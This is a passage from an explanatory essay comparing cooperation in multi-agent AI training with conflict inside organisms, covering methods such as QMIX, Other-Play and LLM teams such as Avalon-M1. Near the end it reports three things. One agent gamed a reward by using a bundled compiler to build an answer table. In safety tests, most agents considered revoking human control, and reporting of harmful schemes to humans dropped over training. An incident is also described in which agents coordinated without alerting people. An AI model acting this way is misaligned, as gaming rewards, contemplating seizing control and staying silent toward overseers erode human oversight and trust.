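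Berner and colleagues briefly tried drawing team spirit at random from four values in each game and letting the network observe the value, hoping the network would explore both selfish and selfless play. They decided this was not helping and stopped.

### Conflict inside organisms

Cells within a body can also conflict, even though they are nearly clonal. Selection among cells favours a cancerous lineage during the body's lifetime, but the lineage usually dies with the body. Selection among bodies favours defences against cancer.

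Selfish genetic elements cause conflict even when all the body cells are genetically identical. A male house mouse with one copy of a stretch of chromosome called the *t* haplotype often passes it to 90 per cent or more of his offspring instead of half, because it impairs sperm that lack it. Mice with two copies usually die before birth or, if male, are sterile. In many plants, mitochondria pass to the next generation only through seeds, and some mitochondrial genes stop the plant from producing pollen. Nuclear genes, which also travel in pollen, have evolved to restore pollen production.

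Cancer requires variation among the body's cells and a way for a variant to multiply inside the body, while a selfish genetic element requires a different route to the next generation from the other genes. The table compares cancer with several kinds of trained or evolved team.

| Group | Do the parts differ genetically or in weights? | Can a part gain at the whole's expense? | Do successful variants multiply inside the whole? |
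|---|---|---|---|
| Body with cancer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shared weights, common team reward | No | No | No |
| Shared weights, own or blended rewards | No | Yes | No |
| Separate weights, common team reward | Yes | No | No |
| Separate weights, winner-take-all | Yes | Yes, if the router responds to the answers | No |
| Mixed robot teams evolved on individual success | Yes | Yes | No, but they spread through the population |

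Gradient training has no close counterpart to cancer, but engineers could create one by replacing other agents during training with copies of the agent the router selects most often. An agent that had learned to get selected would then spread through the team even if it made the team worse.

Winner-take-all is more like the *t* haplotype. An agent that learns to get its answers selected for their style takes a larger share of deployed answers from its competitors, much as the haplotype increases its share of offspring by disabling rival sperm. The likeness is limited because selection strengthens the agent's habits but doesn't make more copies of it. In mice, the haplotype doesn't take over because it harms its carriers, but in training nothing similar limits the agent unless engineers compare the whole system's score with what it would be without that agent. Ben-Gal and Tong warn that ordinary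 reward figures may not reveal the problem.

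## Where is the goal once a centrally trained team acts on its own?

The rewards that determine whether members compete exist only during training. When engineers deploy a team, they usually stop updating the weights and remove every part of the training program that had information about the whole team. The members still cooperate, so it isn't obvious where the team's goal is, or whether the team still has one.

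### What training uses and deployment discards

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a set of StarCraft battles in which each unit observes only what is within a fixed distance and cannot tell a distant team-mate from a dead one. The training program also has the global state, which includes the position, health and latest action of every unit. Training with a central critic uses both kinds of information:

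1. The units fight a battle, each choosing actions from its own observations. The program records these along with the rewards and the global state.
2. The program adjusts the critic so that its estimates come closer to what the team actually earned. The critic receives the global state and, in some methods, every unit's action.
3. The program adjusts each unit's policy, using the critic's estimate to judge whether an action did better or worse than expected.
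4. After many battles, the engineers save the policies and delete the critic.

*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that deleting the critic after training does not change how the members act, because training used it only to adjust their policies. The paper also proves that a central critic and separate local ones give the same gradient on average if the critics take the members' histories as input. A central critic may be easier to train, but it does not fix the coordination failures of members that learn separately.

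### Splitting one value among the members

Other methods leave each member with part of the value estimate. In Q-learning, an agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, which is hard to do for a whole team. Five members with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, and no member observes enough to pick the best one.

Value-decomposition networks (VDN), the method that Sunehag and colleagues used against the lazy agent problem, give each member a network that scores only its own actions. The team's estimated value is the sum of the members' scores:

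$$Q_{tot} = \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i),$$

where *h*ᵢ is again member *i*'s own history. Training moves *Q*ₜₒₜ towards the team's latest reward plus the estimated value of the best joint action in the next situation, and the error adjusts every member's network. After training, Amato notes, each member keeps its own network.

The method works because the members' separate choices add up to the best joint choice. Researchers call this the individual–global–max condition:

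$$\operatorname*{argmax}_{a} Q_{tot} = \big(\operatorname*{argmax}_{a_1} Q_1, \dots, \operatorname*{argmax}_{a_n} Q_n\big).$$

Here argmax means the action with the highest value. A sum always meets the condition, because a member that raises its own score raises the total by the same amount.

Suppose two members each choose A or B, and the team earns the amounts in the table.

| | Member 2 plays A (score 0) | Member 2 plays B (score 1) |
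|---|---|---|
| **Member 1 plays A (score 0)** | 0 | 1 |
| **Member 1 plays B (score 1)** | 1 | 2 |

If each member scores A at 0 and B at 1, every entry is the sum of two scores. Both members prefer B, and the team earns 2. But the sums are the same if member 1 scores A at −5 and B at −4 while member 2 scores them at 5 and 6, so both splits fit the team's reward equally well. A member's scores rank its own actions but don't give the team's expected return, and Rashid and colleagues point out that they are not, strictly speaking, value estimates.

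If the team earned 8 instead of 2 when both play B, no sum would fit. A table that splits into a sum has diagonals with equal totals, and 0 + 8 does not equal 1 + 1. If all four pairs of actions are equally common, the closest fit is −1.5 when neither plays B, 2.5 when one does, and 6.5 when both do. The members would still choose B, but they would underestimate the reward.

That error can make an earlier decision worse. Rashid and colleagues let one member first choose between this table and another in which every pair of actions earns 7. VDN estimated the best result in the first table at 6.51, so the team chose the other table and earned 7. Their method, QMIX, estimated it at 8.00, and the team earned 8.

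QMIX replaces the sum with a mixing network in which the team's value never falls when a member's score rises:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0.$$

Any such monotonic mixture meets the individual–global–max condition. In the example, the members can keep their scores of 0 and 1, and the mixing network turns totals of 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 1 and 8. Other networks use the global state to set the mixing network's weights, which cannot be negative, so the way the scores combine can depend on information that no member has. Across 14 StarCraft battles, QMIX had the highest average win rate of the methods that Rashid and colleagues compared. Engineers can discard the mixing network after training.

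QMIX cannot represent payoffs for which one member's best action depends on what another does at the same moment. Suppose the team earns 2 if both members play A, 8 if both play B and 1 otherwise. Each member then does best by matching its partner. But QMIX's mixture is monotonic, so it has to rank a member's actions in the same order whatever the partner does. Its closest fit values both playing B at 8 and each of the other three pairs at 4/3. The team would still choose B and earn 8, so QMIX can find the best policy without representing the payoffs correctly.

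Rashid and colleagues cite later work showing that the restriction on QMIX can keep it from finding the best policy, and that more exploration makes this worse. The XOR game and the climbing game both have payoffs that QMIX cannot represent. QTRAN can represent many more payoffs, but it performed poorly in the StarCraft battles because its training problem is hard to solve in practice.

### Where the goal could be

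Suppose ten robots have learned on a common team reward to push tokens to the white wall, and the engineers have frozen their weights.

The reward function is the only place where anyone wrote the goal down. It explains why the robots learned to push large tokens, but it no longer influences what they do. If the designer now changed the value of a large token from one point to minus one, the robots would go on pushing large tokens. The reward function would be a better candidate for where the goal is if the robots were still learning, or if they could observe the points and changed their behavior as soon as the points changed.

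The critic comes closest to representing the goal, since it estimates how well the whole team will do. But the deployed robots act the same way without it. It would matter if they used it to compare actions before choosing one. Under VDN or QMIX, each robot keeps its own scores, but these are a poor record of the team's goal. In the QMIX example, a member's scores are 0 and 1 whether the best joint result is worth 2 or 8, because the joint value was represented in the mixing network, which the engineers discarded.

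The robots' weights remain after training and, together with what the robots observe, produce everything they do. The weights might encode the result the robots are meant to bring about, or only movements that used to bring it about. Engineers could test this by moving the white wall to the other side of the arena. If a robot takes its tokens to the wall's new location, and finds another way when something blocks its usual route, its weights represent something like the goal. If it pushes the tokens to where the wall used to be, it has only learned a habit.

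Sometimes only the joint behaviour fits the goal. When two members with separate weights solve the XOR game, one always goes left and the other always goes right. The team was rewarded when their moves differed, but neither network contains anything about being different. Evidence of such a goal would be that the team corrected for disturbances no member could correct alone, for example by sending a guard to replace a broken scorer, while individual members did not do this with other partners. Formal tests of agency try to make this idea precise.

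Another possibility is that the team has no goal, and that talk of one is only an observer's summary of what the team does. This would be the better description if a list of fixed responses predicted the robots' actions as well as the goal did, including in conditions they had not met in training. It fits Ellis and colleagues' StarCraft policy, which received only the time step and so could not have been responding to its enemies.

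The same question applies to organisms, because natural selection isn't present when an animal acts. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has killed the warbler's own young. It does so because birds that responded to begging mouths in their nests left more descendants, even though in this case the response leaves it with none. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued in the early 1990s that organisms carry out adaptations and do not try to maximise fitness. Selection corresponds to the reward function, and the warbler's feeding response corresponds to the trained weights.

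The comparison is compatible with a trained team having goals. A warbler doesn't represent its number of descendants, but it looks for food and avoids hawks, and it changes its behaviour when either moves. Likewise, a robot may represent a token's position relative to the wall without representing the team's points. Gardner and Grafen's theory requires less, since nothing in the group has to represent the group's objective.

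Selection also keeps correcting warblers' behavior. Some birds that cuckoos exploit have evolved to throw out eggs that look wrong. A frozen team gets no such correction until engineers retrain it.

### Partners from another training run

Giving a member a new partner is one way to find out what it has learned. Researchers call the score of partners that trained together self-play, and the score of partners from separate training runs cross-play. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of getting good cross-play scores without letting the partners practise together first.

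*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull one, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A pair that trains together settles on one of the nine and scores 1 every time, but another pair will probably have settled on a different lever. If each pair's choice is random, partners from different pairs match only one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the only one that players who haven't trained together can agree on.

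The training method Other-Play leads to this choice. It pairs the policy with a copy of itself and randomly relabels, for the copy, everything that can be relabelled without changing the game. In the lever game this shuffles the nine equal levers, so if the policy favours one of them, its partner usually pulls another. Relabelling doesn't affect the 0.9 lever, so the policy learns to pull that one.

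Hu and colleagues then used the card game Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must build stacks of cards using a limited number of hints. A perfect score is 25. They trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three random starting points for each design. Each agent then played with every other agent trained by the same method.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
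|---|---|---|
| SAD, a leading method at the time | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an additional task (predicting which of its cards are playable) | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with the additional task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost the same, so they don't reveal the problem. SAD agents had learned private codes. One agent hinted at the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, and another took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

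These results are evidence against locating a self-play team's goal in any single member. The same weights scored about 24 points with one partner and 2.5 with another, so the score depended on how well the two partners fit together. The members had learned private conventions rather than a general goal of helping any partner.

Failing with a stranger does not prove that an agent lacks the goal. A driver who wants to avoid accidents may still crash in a country where people drive on the other side. But after a near miss, the driver will usually change sides. The SAD agents had no reason to learn to adapt like this, because in training their partner always knew the code. A better test would check whether an agent falls back on the plain meaning of its hints once its partner has misread several. The agent has little time to do this in Hanabi, because the game ends after three mistakes.

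Parts from different bodies work together more easily than agents from different training runs. Pig insulin controlled blood sugar in human patients for decades. It worked because pigs and people inherited the hormone and the response to it from a common ancestor. Two training runs that start from different random weights have no common ancestor, so nothing keeps their agents' signals compatible.

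### How private are the conventions?

A common team reward does not always produce private conventions. The published self-play agent that Hu and colleagues used in their tests with people scored 23.99 in self-play and 20.99 with agents that differed only in their random starting point. However, 20 members of a board game club, who were familiar with the game but not experts, averaged only 9.15 points with this agent, compared with 15.75 with the best Other-Play agent.

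Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found that an ordinary method, adding an entropy bonus to the policy gradient, could avoid most of the problem. The bonus leaves the reward unchanged but pushes the policy to keep its choices random, which delays its commitment to any one convention. They proved that, for policies stored as a table, a large enough bonus leads gradient training to the same joint policy from any starting point, and that this policy never depends on arbitrary labels. In Hanabi, standard PPO with a bonus several times larger than some earlier work used had almost equal self-play and cross-play scores. In the memory card game Yokai, however, a bonus large enough to make every run agree produced extremely poor play.

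Other-Play has limits too. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 in self-play but 17.36 in cross-play. The paper's own method trains agents to interpret a partner's past actions as if the partner had acted at random, so the actions cannot carry a secret code. The gap between its two scores was much smaller. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) observes that training with a wide variety of partners, a common alternative, often fails to prepare agents for new ones.

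Most of these tests compare runs of the same code. Separate engineering teams would write their own versions, and the differences might matter. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, varied details of the code for Other-Play in Yokai and kept the 11 versions that played well enough. Agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from a different one, which is not a meaningful difference. The study covered only one game and one method.

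Removing private conventions can also leave agents with nothing to coordinate on. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two players must pick the same one of five cards. Under Other-Play, no colour or position can be special, so the players can do no better than guess, and they match one time in five. Letting each agent observe which cards its partner's network is attending to raised cross-play scores in this game and in two harder tasks, but the partners still need this channel after training.

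Language models enter such games with conventions from their general training. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or off to signal to Bob. The pair gains 10 points if Bob guesses the animal correctly and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can also give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, which guarantees the pair 5. Without an agreed code, Bob is as likely to misread the light as to read it correctly, so the pair averages 0 points if he guesses.

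Gemini 3 Pro consistently switched the light on for a cat, so it did well when paired with itself. GPT-5.2 tended to take the light to mean a dog, so the two models failed together. Hayler and colleagues then told the models that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 had previously given up reward to show Bob the animal about 75 per cent of the time, but now it did so only about 5 per cent of the time. Otherwise it switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light, and the copies had no shared code despite having the same weights.

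A short written rule against arbitrary conventions, given to both players, led the models to consistently choose the safe 5 points. It lowered the failure rate in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five of nine for GPT-5.2. The rule did harm in games where partners could have worked out a convention as they played, because the models always took the safe option and never tried to form one.

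## What happened when language-model agents were trained with one reward and one set of weights?

The language models in Hayler and colleagues' signalling game were either strangers to each other or copies with no agreed code. Two projects published in 2026 instead trained teams of language-model agents that shared one set of weights and one reward. One project trained a large model on long, varied tasks. The other trained very small models on two puzzles and ran comparisons that were impractical for the larger project.

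### A chief agent and eight copies

The larger project comes from the company General Reasoning. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters, about 12 billion of them active at a time. When a task arrives, one copy of the model acts as chief executive. It writes a plan and hires up to eight specialists, each another copy of the model with a job title and description that the chief executive wrote. It can also fire them and hire others.

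The agents share files, an archive for longer documents and a message board. Each agent can also look up everything a team-mate has read or written, including its private reasoning, so it can learn far more about its team-mates than the robots with three-centimetre sensors could. But it can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so it has to decide what to read.

Training uses groups of 16 attempts at the same task. A team's reward for an attempt is the sum of its members' rewards, and the attempt's advantage depends on how that sum compares with those of the other attempts in the group. Every token any member wrote gets that advantage, whether or not it helped. The method does not use a counterfactual baseline, Shapley values or any other estimate of what each member contributed.

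This creates a lot of noise, because a single attempt can run to millions of word fragments. Zarov and colleagues dealt with the noise mainly by averaging. Each of their 200 updates used at least 200 groups, and later as many as 900, or 3,200 to 14,400 attempts per update. They still consider this small for the problem and doubt that the method alone would work for teams of hundreds.

The tasks came from 147 environments and included rebuilding software in another programming language, betting on sports and writing mathematical proofs. A time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five, gave the agents a reason to work in parallel. Teams received more reward for getting more done before the deadline, but nothing extra for finishing early.

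The reward also had parts that did not measure the outcome. A team lost reward for hiring fewer specialists than its budget allowed and for faulty tool calls. The first penalty means that the agents did not learn to form teams solely because teams did better. About a fifth of the attempts used a single agent, so the model also practised working alone.

Zarov and colleagues compare the shared weights to a gene pool because training reinforces the roles that succeed. The genome of a clone is a closer match, since a gene pool contains competing variants and this team has only one set of weights.

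### What the team added

During training, the average score on 16 benchmarks that the agents had not trained on rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent. This average covers team sizes from one agent to a chief-executive agent with eight specialists. At the end of training, the largest team beat a single copy of the model on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, by an average of 3.6 points (p = 0.03).

A large team also does much more computation, typically writing four to eight times as much as a single agent. Zarov and colleagues therefore added two controls. In one, a single copy could not submit its answer until it had written as much as the large team. In the other, eight copies attempted the task without communicating, and the same model then read their work and chose one answer. The table gives some of the scores as percentages.

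| Benchmark | One copy | Team with eight specialists | One copy, writing as much as the team | Eight separate attempts, one chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (olympiad proofs) | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| JobBench (professional tasks) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| DRACO-Internal (research reports) | 50.5 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| BrowseComp-Internal (finding obscure facts) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
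| HealthBench (medical questions) | 49.4 | 50.5 | 56.4 | 48.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, hard set (software repair) | 27.5 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

On the proofs, most of the team's gain came from extra computation, since a single copy that wrote as much as the team scored almost the same. Across the 11 benchmarks where the team beat the single copy and this control was available, extra writing by one copy recovered about four fifths of the team's gain. The eight separate attempts were less than a point behind the team on average.

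The team's advantage over separate attempts was largest on JobBench, where members could divide the work and combine the results. Separate attempts did better on BrowseComp-Internal, where at least one of eight searches often finds the obscure fact and the model can recognise the right answer when it reads it.

The team's more reliable gain was in speed. It took about a third as long as the single copy that wrote as much (48 minutes instead of 132 on a typical proof, for example) and a little over half as long as the separate attempts. Zarov and colleagues estimated these times by assuming fixed reading and writing speeds and adding the measured time for tools.

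Larger teams were not always better. The proof score was 43.7 per cent with two specialists and 45.2 with four, then fell to 39.0 with eight. On software repair, two specialists raised the score from 27.5 to 35.3 per cent, but eight lowered it to 23.5. That benchmark had only 51 tasks, each attempted once, so the eight-specialist team solved 12 and the single copy solved 14. On Terminal-Bench, the number of tasks solved fell from 43 to 37 out of 89. In a simulated season of sports betting, the single copy lost about 4 per cent of its money and the largest team lost 23 per cent.

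Some evidence suggests that training made the team useful. Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA trained from the same base model by a different method, did worse on 12 of the 16 benchmarks when it worked as an eight-specialist team with the same tools, by 2.7 points on average. Zarov and colleagues caution that it may have had trouble with unfamiliar tools rather than with cooperating.

The experiments did not include a single agent trained with the same amount of computation on the same environments. Without that run, nobody can tell how much of the model's ability came from training as a team and how much from 200 updates on a wide range of tasks. The model beat Nemotron 3 Super on 17 of 18 benchmarks even when both worked alone.

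### Four small copies and a control

In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) included the missing control in a much smaller experiment. They trained teams of four copies of a small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters for one task and 1.7 billion for the other. No agent was a leader or had a role. Each worked on its own copy of the task and decided when to send and read messages.

Every member received the same reward,

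$$R = S\,(1 - 0.25f),$$

where *S* is 1 if any member got the right answer and 0 otherwise, and *f* is the share of the team's writing allowance that it used. A team that succeeded with half its allowance received 0.875, and a team that failed received nothing. Messages earned no bonus. As in Avalon-M1, training compared several attempts at the same problem and gave every word fragment its team's advantage.

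In the first task, each agent received a private number between 1 and 99, and the team succeeded if any member submitted all the numbers in order. No agent could do this alone. Teams trained on the common reward succeeded 93 per cent of the time. When each agent was rewarded only for submitting a correct list itself, teams succeeded 13 per cent of the time, even though all four agents ran the same weights. Teams trained to imitate successful teams, without reinforcement learning, succeeded 35 per cent of the time.

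Over training, more and more of the agents rewarded individually read their team-mates' numbers before sending their own, and many ended up never sending theirs. Sending a number helps only the other agents, so training on individual rewards gave no credit for it. The same lack of credit for helping others led two copies to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and here it appeared in language models that were free to send helpful messages.

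Under the common reward, agents moved towards the simplest exchange that works. Early in training, about half the teams included a member that never sent its number. By the end, every member broadcast its number exactly once in about 80 per cent of teams. The few early teams that did this succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than teams that conversed through direct messages, which gave training a strong signal. The agents' instructions included an example of broadcasting, so they did not invent it, but they had seen no demonstrations of the whole exchange.

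The second task was a maze with one exit, which any agent could find alone. Jha and colleagues compared the teams with agents that had trained alone on the same number of attempts and then searched independently. With four agents, the team's advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With six, the advantage was about seven percentage points and remained significant. Groups of independent agents also succeed more often as they grow, because only one agent has to find the exit, and with many agents both approaches nearly always succeeded.

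Messages mattered in the maze because copies tend to make the same choices. Like the members in the XOR game, they needed some way to become different. Every agent saw the doors of a room listed in the same order, and without messages the agents tended to start with the first one, so they did much worse when the exit was behind the third. Agents that could send messages claimed different branches and reported dead ends, and their success hardly depended on where the exit was. Removing messages lowered the team's success rate by 19 percentage points.

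In the maze, agents trained on their own rewards did as well as agents trained on the common reward. Jha and colleagues explain that reports from team-mates help each agent find the exit for itself. That gives agents a reason to read reports, but less of a reason to send them. Agents may have kept sending reports because they began from demonstrations that already included messages. Without those demonstrations, the team had no significant advantage over agents trained alone.

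The number-sharing agents still did far better than the controls in teams of eight and twelve, larger than those they had trained in, but they struggled in teams of sixteen. If each number had a 95 per cent chance of being sent, read and recorded correctly, an agent in a team of four would have the complete list 86 per cent of the time, and an agent in a team of sixteen only 46 per cent.

The experiments covered only two tasks, with one training run per condition, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The gap between 93 and 13 per cent is much harder to explain that way, and Jha and colleagues also traced the change in behaviour that produced it.

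### Lead engineers and reviewers

The Avalon-M1 teams had more freedom to organise themselves. At first, all the specialists in a team usually reported to the chief executive. In the environments where teams built software, "lead" roles such as Lead Engineer made up about 1 per cent of hires for the first 80 updates and 11 per cent by the end. On a benchmark not used in training, their share rose from about 2 to 8.2 per cent.

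Leads became the centre of their teams, and other specialists read the lead's work 15 times as often as they read another colleague's. Leads did little managing. They made about twice as many calls to tools that did productive work as other specialists, and 6.5 per cent of their calls were for coordination, compared with 31 per cent for the rest. Typically, the lead wrote the main program while others tested, reviewed or extended it.

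The opening plans changed in the same direction. Plans that split the program into components, one for each specialist, fell from 71 to 36 per cent, while plans with one main builder and separate testers and reviewers rose from 22 to 49 per cent. The share of teams in which at least one member judged another's work rose from 40 to 67 per cent, though reviewers were sometimes wrong. In one chemistry task, an agent correctly read a ring as having four atoms, a reviewer said it had three, and the agent had to correct the reviewer.

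The share of attempts in which a specialist's reasoning included a plan or offer to help a team-mate also rose, from about 10 per cent at the start of training to almost 60 per cent near the end. A common team reward encourages such help because a team-mate's progress counts as much as one's own.

Coordination took time away from the work. Zarov and colleagues modelled its cost by supposing that each link between two agents takes up a share *c* of each one's time. If all *n* agents talk to one another, each has *n* − 1 links and spends *c*(*n* − 1) of its time on them. If they communicate through a reporting tree, there are only *n* − 1 links in the whole team, so the average share is

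$$\frac{2c(n-1)}{n}.$$

The tree model fitted the data well with *c* at about 0.16. It predicts that coordination takes 16 per cent of working time for two agents and 29 per cent for nine, and the measured figures were 12 and 29 per cent. The fit depends on counting the use of shared documents as coordination. In the larger teams, specialists spent more time coordinating with each other than with the chief executive, so those teams were not pure trees.

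Doubling the number of specialists multiplied the lines of code by only about 1.3. The increase was larger in open-ended tasks than in tasks with a fixed specification, where there may have been less left to write.

Each specialist had read a different job title and description, so these roles came from differences in context, as the theory of specialisation with shared weights requires. The roles last for one attempt, and then another copy starts as chief executive and hires a new team.

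It is uncertain how much of this structure came from the reward. The designers supplied the chief executive, the hiring tools and the penalty for small teams. The model had learned from human text, which often describes companies with lead engineers, and from examples written by another language model. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge these influences and do not claim to know which of the new practices raised the scores. Teams that spent a moderate amount of time coordinating earned more than those that spent very little or very much, but harder problems may also call for more coordination.

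### Games with other payoffs

A shared reward gives agents the same measure of success, but that measure may not match what the designers wanted. In one training environment, a team had to write a C compiler, and its tools included a finished compiler meant for other purposes. One agent used the finished compiler to build a table of the right answers and scored 1,247 points, while the best honest attempt had scored 289. Zarov and colleagues found many such loopholes and had to keep repairing the environments during training.

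They also wanted to know how training on a collective reward affects behaviour in situations where that reward does not apply. At ten points during training, they had groups of copies of the model play games used to study human cooperation.

In a public-goods game, each player decides how much of its money to put into a pool that benefits everyone. The group does best if everyone contributes everything, but each player does better by keeping its money. Contributions averaged 81 per cent after 100 updates and 31 per cent after 150. They recovered to 50–53 per cent by the end, about the same as at update 50. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 per cent throughout.

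In the stag hunt, eight players each choose to hunt a stag, which needs at least six hunters, or a hare, which guarantees a small payoff. Everyone would prefer a successful stag hunt, so the difficulty is trusting enough others to join. The share choosing the stag fell from 98 to 56 per cent over training. Agents mentioned the safety of the hare more often in their reasoning, but explicitly self-interested reasoning did not increase.

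A player that expects only four hunters is right to choose the hare, even if it cares about the others. The stag result therefore resembles the climbing game, where members settled on a safe action because they could not rely on their partners, and is not evidence that the agents had become more selfish. The public-goods result comes closer to such evidence, because a player that valued everyone's money equally would always contribute, with or without punishment.

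In another game, two teams of players could spend tokens to harm each other. They spent 56 per cent of their tokens this way at update 50, about 2 per cent at updates 150 to 165, and 10 to 12 per cent near the end. They kept the other tokens or spent them on their own team, and never put more than 1 per cent into a pool that would have benefited both teams.

Agents also failed to help their own group in a few extreme cases. In one test, a stranded crew of eight had enough air for only six, so two had to leave and die. At almost every stage of training, enough agents left in time. But in 2 of 30 runs after the final update, the crew drew lots, most of the agents chosen stayed, and everyone still aboard ran out of air.

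Zarov and colleagues conclude that training made cooperation more conditional. It persisted where rules enforced it or where it was advantageous within the game, and declined where it depended on trust. Contributions to the public good rose up to update 100 but fell by update 150. They should have stayed high if the common reward had taught the model to care about other agents' payoffs in general. But all these checkpoints come from one training run, so another run might not show the same rise and fall.

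### Refusing and reporting

Zarov and colleagues based their safety tests on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. In that incident, OpenAI agents coordinated through an improvised message board, although no designer had organised them as a team, and none of them alerted a human. Each test gave agents a chance to do something harmful and a way to report the problem to people.

In the first test, agents could revoke a human committee's control over them. In the second, engineers were asked to sign a doctored safety report for a dangerous product. In the third, agents planted by the researchers urged the others to join a cyberattack that would help them pass an evaluation. The researchers ran each test 30 times at each of the ten points in training.

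| Test | Harmful act | Reporting after 50 updates | Reporting later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control from humans | No agent did it | In every run | In at most 7 per cent of runs from update 100 |
| Doctored safety report | At least 99 per cent of engineers refused | 68 per cent of engineers | Fell to 36–38 per cent, recovered to 68, ended at 53 |
| Cyberattack | No agent took part | In 77 per cent of runs | In 3 per cent of runs or fewer from update 150, and none from update 186 |

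The agents usually recognised the problem. In the first test, between 88 and 98 per cent of them considered taking control, but none did so. In the cyberattack test, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluators in 97 per cent or more of runs until update 180, even after almost all reporting had stopped. That figure fell to 70 per cent by the end.

One possible cause, according to Zarov and colleagues, is that training never rewarded agents for telling anyone outside the team. They stress that their experiments don't isolate this cause. They had no version of the model trained alone for comparison, and they cite earlier work in which single agents also reported less when tasks were more complex or when they had other actions available. Also, in the cyberattack test, a different model controlled the planted agents for the last three measurements.

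Reporting declined during the same training in which specialists offered each other more help. A common team reward gives an agent a reason to help its team-mates but none to inform an inspector, so both trends could have the same cause. To test this, Zarov and colleagues plan to reward outside reporting in some environments and see whether it returns in the tests.

### Teams trained in other ways

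Most developers have been reluctant to train every member on one unchanged reward. According to Zarov and colleagues, Moonshot AI trained only the orchestrator, the agent that divides up the work, in its Kimi K2.5 system and kept the subagents' weights frozen. The company explained that it is difficult to tell which agent deserves credit and that training all the agents at once is unstable.

Freezing the subagents makes this a single-learner problem again, because their behaviour becomes part of the orchestrator's environment and there is only one agent to credit. But the subagents then can't learn to help. If the agents with private numbers had been frozen with a habit of keeping quiet, training the orchestrator could not have changed that habit, although better instructions might have got them to share the numbers.

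The approach scales to large groups. Zhang notes that Moonshot reports up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps for Kimi K2.5. The model's training included a measure meant to penalise an orchestrator for starting many subagents without making real progress in parallel.

According to Zarov and colleagues, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with a team reward for the outcome, plus a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for slowness. Such a bonus can help agents discover teamwork before it improves the outcome, but it can also reward them for collaborating when they would do better alone. Avalon-M1's penalty for hiring too few specialists has the same weakness. The cleanest evidence that a shared reward is enough to teach cooperation therefore comes from the four small copies, which were penalized for the messages they wrote.

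Agents can also organise themselves without any training during the task. Zarov and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on tests of the model. A team of 100 agents with only messaging tools worked on translating mathematics into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. About a dozen of them became sub-leaders between the lead agent and the rest. On a task involving a knowledge base, agents running the same model did not form a second tier.

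Telling agents to form a hierarchy is less effective. In an Anthropic experiment, swarms of agents spent 12 hours building a computer game. Some were told to form particular kinds of team, and others had to take assignments from a chief executive. Neither group did much better than agents told only to form teams and work together, and all the games were bad. As the number of agents rose from 10 to 80, a smaller share of the code changes they proposed made it into the game.

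The Opus 5.5 team shows that a language model can already form a hierarchy when a task seems to call for one, so the idea of using lead engineers in Avalon-M1 need not have come from the common reward. How often the chief executive hired a lead did change over Avalon-M1's 200 updates. Training a second copy of the same model with the same tools and environments, but with a separate reward for each agent, would show whether the common reward caused that change.

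## What differs when members' interests are aligned by a designer and not by evolution?

The engineers who trained Avalon-M1 defined success and gave every agent the same score for it. The cells of a body share interests without a designer because they descend from one cell, and bodies have evolved several mechanisms that stop those interests from diverging again.

### Who sets the objective

A designer can give any group of agents the same objective with a line of code, whether or not they share weights. Natural selection can align members' interests only through kinship and the repression of competition within the group.

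The designer's objective can also stay fixed. Abrantes and colleagues point out that animals learn from internal rewards such as pleasure and pain, which evolution adjusts slowly. Other animals evolve at the same time, so the rewards that would serve an animal best keep changing. The kinship-weighted reward in their simulation avoids this lag, but they say it is "given by God" and possible only in a simulation.

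Designers can also write an objective that doesn't match what they wanted, as with the compiler loophole in Avalon-M1's training. This mismatch can't arise in evolution, because selection for reproductive success wasn't meant to achieve anyone's goal.

### How bodies and colonies limit cheating

A clonal body does not stay perfectly clonal, because every cell division can introduce a mutation. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* (Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin, 2024) describes two mechanisms that limit the damage.

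One way evolution aligns the interests of a body's cells is the single-cell bottleneck, in which each new body grows from one cell. A selfish mutant can spread inside a body by exploiting the cells around it. But a body that grows from a mutant egg consists entirely of mutants, which have no cooperators to exploit.

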